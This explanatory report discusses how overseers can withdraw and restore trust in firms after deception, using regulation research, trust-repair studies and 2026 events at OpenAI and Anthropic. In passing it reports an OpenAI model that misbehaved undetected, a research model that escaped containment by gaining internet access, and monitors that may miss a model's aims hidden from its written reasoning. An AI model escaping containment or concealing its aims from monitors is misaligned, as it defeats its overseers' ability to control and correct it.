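When directors are sued personally, their insurers can end up paying. In 2021 Boeing shareholders settled for $237.5 million a claim that the company's directors had neglected air safety, and the directors' insurers paid. Prison is harder to pass on to someone else, and a US court sentenced one Volkswagen manager to seven years for his part in the emissions deception. Personal penalties should fall on people who knew of a deception or deliberately avoided learning of it. If executives were personally liable for every fault in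 a product, they would have the same reason to hide faults as a firm that gets no credit for reporting them.

The greater risk is that executives will arrange not to learn of evidence against their firm's safety claims. One answer comes from American law on company accounts, which since 2002 has required the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to certify its financial reports. Someone who knowingly certifies a false report can face up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if the act was wilful. A buyer or regulator could ask a named executive to certify a developer's main safety claims in the same way, and to confirm that staff had a working channel for reporting contrary evidence. If a claim later proved false, investigators could start with that executive's messages.

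## Withdrawing and restoring trust after a breach

A court can make the seller of the X-ray program pay for the tumours the program missed, but the hospital still has to decide whether to keep using the program and whether to believe the seller's next report. If the fault was an honest mistake, the seller can repair the program and the hospital's doctors can retest it on scans with known diagnoses. The retest should include scans from every type of scanner, because a repair for older machines may make the program worse on newer ones. If the seller lied, a repair is not enough, because the hospital no longer knows which of the seller's other statements were true.

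In the earlier calculation, a reported pass lowered the risk that a model was unsafe from 10% to 1.1% if the developer was certain to report honestly. If the developer would report a pass whatever the tests found, the risk stays at 10%, as if nobody had tested the model.

### Which evidence to redo

The hospital can keep the evidence that other people produced without depending on the seller.

| Evidence | After an honest fault | After a proven deception |
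|---|---|---|
| The seller's own test results | Redo the tests that the fault or the repair could affect | Set them all aside until someone else has repeated them or checked the original records |
| An outside laboratory's tests of a copy from the seller | Keep them, except where they missed the fault | Keep them only if a digital fingerprint or a comparison with ordinary use shows that the copy was genuine |
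| An auditor's conclusions from company records | Keep them | Find out who selected the records, and look for gaps |
| The hospital's own records of missed tumours | Keep them | Keep them |
| The seller's admissions against its own interest | Keep them | Usually keep them, but check whether a small admission hides a larger fault |

How far the doubt should spread depends on who lied and when. If one salesman invented a figure in May and his managers knew nothing, the hospital should recheck what he told it. If the head of testing approved the lie, every result her department has produced since she took charge is in doubt.

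A dishonest firm can still make a good product. If the hospital's own tests show that the program works, switching it off might harm patients. The hospital could keep the version it tested and refuse each update until its doctors have tested it.

### Apologies, denials and the temptation to call a lie a mistake

In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim, Ferrin and colleagues compared apology and denial as responses to an accusation. They showed 200 students a filmed job interview with an accountant and asked them to judge her as a hiring manager would. The recruiter mentioned an accusation that she had understated a client's income on a tax return. Some participants heard that she had not known the tax rules, and others that she had done it on purpose. She then either apologised and promised it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

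A second experiment, with 444 students, added an official ruling that she was guilty or innocent.

| Accusation | Her response | Integrity, guilt unknown | Integrity, found guilty | Hiring, guilt unknown | Hiring, found guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Apology | 5.32 | 4.60 | 4.56 | 4.21 |
| Ignorance | Denial | 4.27 | 2.62 | 4.22 | 2.85 |
| Intent | Apology | 2.73 | 2.63 | 3.57 | 4.07 |
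| Intent | Denial | 4.39 | 2.72 | 4.45 | 2.82 |

*Average ratings on seven-point scales; higher is better for the accountant*

While her guilt was uncertain, the accused woman did better to apologise if the accusation was ignorance and to deny it if the accusation was intent. Kim and colleagues argue that people treat one mistake as weak evidence of incompetence, because competent people sometimes perform badly, and that an apology for it promises improvement. But people assume that only a dishonest person acts dishonestly, so they take an apology for deceit as proof of dishonesty. The pattern was absent from some measures, such as ratings of her competence in the first experiment.

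The tax return was the same in every version. When the accountant apologised and was then found guilty, her integrity rating was 4.60 if she had been accused of ignorance and 2.63 if she had been accused of intent. A firm that has deceived its customers therefore has a reason to call the deception an error and apologise for that. False denials also did little extra harm by some measures. After a finding of intent, a denial left her integrity rating about the same as an apology would have, although it lowered her hiring score from 4.07 to 2.82.

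Later findings are mostly consistent with this. In *Silence Speaks Volumes*, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) found in two experiments in different countries that saying nothing is a poor response to either accusation, since it neither disputes guilt nor promises improvement. The pattern seems to extend to organisations. *An Empirical Examination of Organisational Trust Recovery* compared six ways of winning back customers and found apology and denial the most effective. In *Denial outperforms apology*, Fuoli et al. tested companies' responses and found that denial worked better. Rhodes, Clarke and Yamaguchi reviewed earlier research and add that apologies seem more sincere when they mention changes in procedure.

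These studies measure which words restore trust, but an overseer needs to know whether the firm deserves that trust. The hospital should therefore find out what the seller knew, and when, before it accepts the word "mistake" in a settlement or a press release.

### From persuasion to exclusion

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed that regulators begin with persuasion and become harsher only if a firm does not cooperate. Their ladder runs from persuasion through warning letters, civil penalties and criminal penalties to the suspension and finally the loss of a licence. The regulator moves back down when the firm reforms. Persuasion costs little and keeps the goodwill of firms that mean to comply, while the higher rungs give other firms a reason to cooperate. The middle rungs matter because a firm can guess that a regulator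 whose only penalty is closure will seldom use it.

American states escalated in a similar way against OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, first with a joint letter, then with subpoenas and then with California's lawsuit. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena three weeks after the letter, and *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported one from Delaware in November. Because several states are acting separately, OpenAI can't be sure that cooperating with one will persuade the others to ease their pressure.

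For an AI product, an overseer needs one ladder for the system and another for the firm.

| Step | The system | The firm |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Ask for a repair by a certain date | Ask for a correction and the records behind it |
| Warning | Limit the program to scanners on which it works | Give notice that another false statement will end the contract |
| Penalty | Withhold payment until the program passes a retest | Seek damages, and make the firm pay for an auditor it did not choose |
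| Suspension | Switch the program off until it passes | Sign no new contracts, and accept none of the firm's own test results |
| Exclusion | Replace the program | Bar the firm from bidding |

The right steps on the two ladders can differ on the same day. If a program misses 15 tumours in 100 on older scanners, the hospital should stop using it on those scanners at once, even if the seller is honest and reported the fault itself. The hospital can still use persuasion with that seller.

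Ayres and Braithwaite's approach is vulnerable to deception. The regulator moves to tougher measures when a firm fails to cooperate, but a skilful liar can seem cooperative by answering letters promptly. Once an overseer has proof of a serious lie, it makes sense to start with an outside auditor and a penalty instead of another request for information.

### The case against starting with suspicion

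An overseer who treats every firm as a suspect from the beginning may get less voluntary cooperation. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) reports an experiment in which one participant, the agent, had 120 points and chose how many to give up for another, the principal, who received two points for each. The principal could first force the agent to give up a small minimum or leave the choice free. When the minimum was 10, agents gave up an average of 23 points if left free and 17.5 if controlled. Most agents who reacted badly said they saw control as a sign of distrust. A minimum of 20 lowered the average much less, partly because agents could no longer give less than 20.

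The effect may be smaller than this suggests. Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the low and medium versions three times with 364 participants. They found mostly small hidden costs, and their results "largely conflict with those of the original study".

An inspector can offend a company's engineers, though not the company itself, and much of what an overseer wants from those engineers is voluntary. An engineer who expects blame may answer only the questions on the form and leave out an odd result that nobody asked about. Managers may also treat a minimum number of tests as the right number. These are good reasons to avoid accusing people without evidence, but weaker reasons to avoid routine checks, because a rule that applies to every developer does not single anyone out, and most people accept that a hospital must protect its patients.

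The experiment also left out deception, since an agent who gave up little was selfish but had told no lies. Stricter checks on a firm that has lied are a response to what it did. Relaxing them to protect its staff's goodwill would put patients at risk for a small and uncertain benefit.

### What counts as a sign of good faith

What a firm does while under suspicion is good evidence of its honesty only if an honest firm would be much more likely to do it than a dishonest one. Firms often point to something expensive they have done, and the expense matters, but it isn't enough on its own. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a firm is acting in bad faith. If 90% of honest firms and 30% of dishonest ones would let the regulator's auditor search their records, the firm's agreement lowers that chance to 25%. Honest firms are more likely to agree because a search would only take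 up some staff time, while it could expose what a dishonest firm is hiding. An apology that every firm would publish leaves the chance at 50%.

OpenAI took several expensive steps in 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed in July that the company had paused internal access to a model after it misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused more work after the Hugging Face attack. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it stopped one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also expanded its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. If staff can't dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work.

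Two weeks is about 4% of a year, a real loss of time for a firm in a race. But a dishonest developer might also stop for two weeks, to repair its security or calm regulators, and outsiders could not verify that training had stopped. OpenAI could have let an auditor check the claim by comparing the dates with its computing logs and its cloud suppliers' bills. The monitoring is better evidence because it takes resources for as long as it runs, and an auditor could test it by staging a harmless breach and timing the response. It may still miss problems, however. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that a model's written reasoning, which the monitors read, does not always reveal its aims.

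In November OpenAI disclosed that it had paused again, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Pausing and disclosing it is evidence of the firm's candour, but the escape, weeks after the new controls, is evidence that OpenAI still had trouble containing its models.

Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Giving up a launch costs sales, and anyone could see that the model was not released, but outsiders could not tell whether safety was the only reason. A firm may also drop a model that is too expensive or too weak to sell. An auditor could determine the reasons from the test results and the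 minutes of the decision, which OpenAI could share privately.

### Promises that a firm cannot withdraw alone

Unlike a pause, which concerns the past, a binding promise limits what a firm can do later. In October 2025 OpenAI accepted conditions so that California and Delaware would not object to it turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public mission as well as profit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions, which include keeping the original nonprofit in control of the company and requiring directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

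The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) makes these promises harder to escape. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to certain major changes, such as giving up control of the company. The state's agreement not to object also depends on OpenAI having disclosed all important facts. Large buyers could copy this clause, so that a seller that hides a bad result risks the whole contract.

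Outsiders have a harder time finding out whether the arrangement works. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, reviewed the evidence in September. It credits the safety committee with some activity, since its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed. But it found no public sign that the committee, made up of part-time board members, had its own staff. OpenAI had also not yet named a second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, as it was required to do within a year of the restructuring.

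It is also unclear whether anyone told the committee about the escapes before the Hugging Face attack. The committee's power to halt a release would not have prevented an attack during internal testing, but it also oversees development, so it could have demanded better containment. Minutes showing what the committee heard in May and June would be more informative than the agreement. California and Delaware are in a good position to ask for them.

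### Anthropic's withdrawn commitment

A firm can drop a promise that it alone controls, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it ended its unilateral commitment to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that, after OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said its commitment to safe scaling had not changed and its guardrails prevented the misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Axios added that "neither is stopping", though both companies had slowed or limited some releases.

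The argument about competitors may be right, since a pause by one careful firm could leave the world no safer if its rivals carried on. But Anthropic had competitors when it made the promise, so people who relied on it could fairly ask why this objection came later. One answer is that the race sped up and governments did less than the company had hoped. Another is that the promise helped the company's reputation, and the company objected only when keeping it looked likely to be expensive.

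Openly dropping a commitment is different from secretly breaking it. Dropping it openly would still be bad faith if Anthropic had never meant to keep it, but only internal records from the time could show that. Even if Anthropic was sincere, an overseer should give less weight to its next voluntary promise and ask it to put that promise in a contract it cannot change alone.

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The statement's organisers also cite the February decision. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, from safety researchers as well as people who want AI to advance faster. The signers may have had different reasons, and their number does not establish any particular fault. The accusation is mainly of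 inconsistency and recklessness, not concealment, so a hospital considering an Anthropic model would still need to test the model and check the company's statements about it.

### How long restoration takes

A repaired program can return to use as soon as it passes its retests, but a firm that lied has to build a new record of accurate statements. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 90% chance that the seller is still acting in bad faith. Suppose also that honest sellers get 1% of their statements wrong and dishonest sellers get only 20% wrong, because they tell the truth whenever it suits them. Each accurate statement then multiplies the odds of bad faith by 0.80 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.81. The seller would have to make 21 accurate statements in a row to bring the chance of bad faith below 10%. One false statement would multiply the odds by 20, cancelling the effect of about 14 accurate ones.

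These figures are invented, but they illustrate why people are right to give a lie more weight than an honest report. They assume that the hospital checks each statement itself and that the seller doesn't know which ones will matter. Twenty-one accurate statements about delivery dates would reveal little about how the seller reports missed tumours.

The hospital could begin by repeating every safety test and later repeat only a random fifth of them, returning to full checks if it finds an unexplained discrepancy. Dismissing the managers who lied may justify restoring trust sooner, unless their successors knew about the lie and kept quiet. The seller can also regain trust faster by reporting a fault that nobody else had found, since a dishonest firm would be much less likely to do so.
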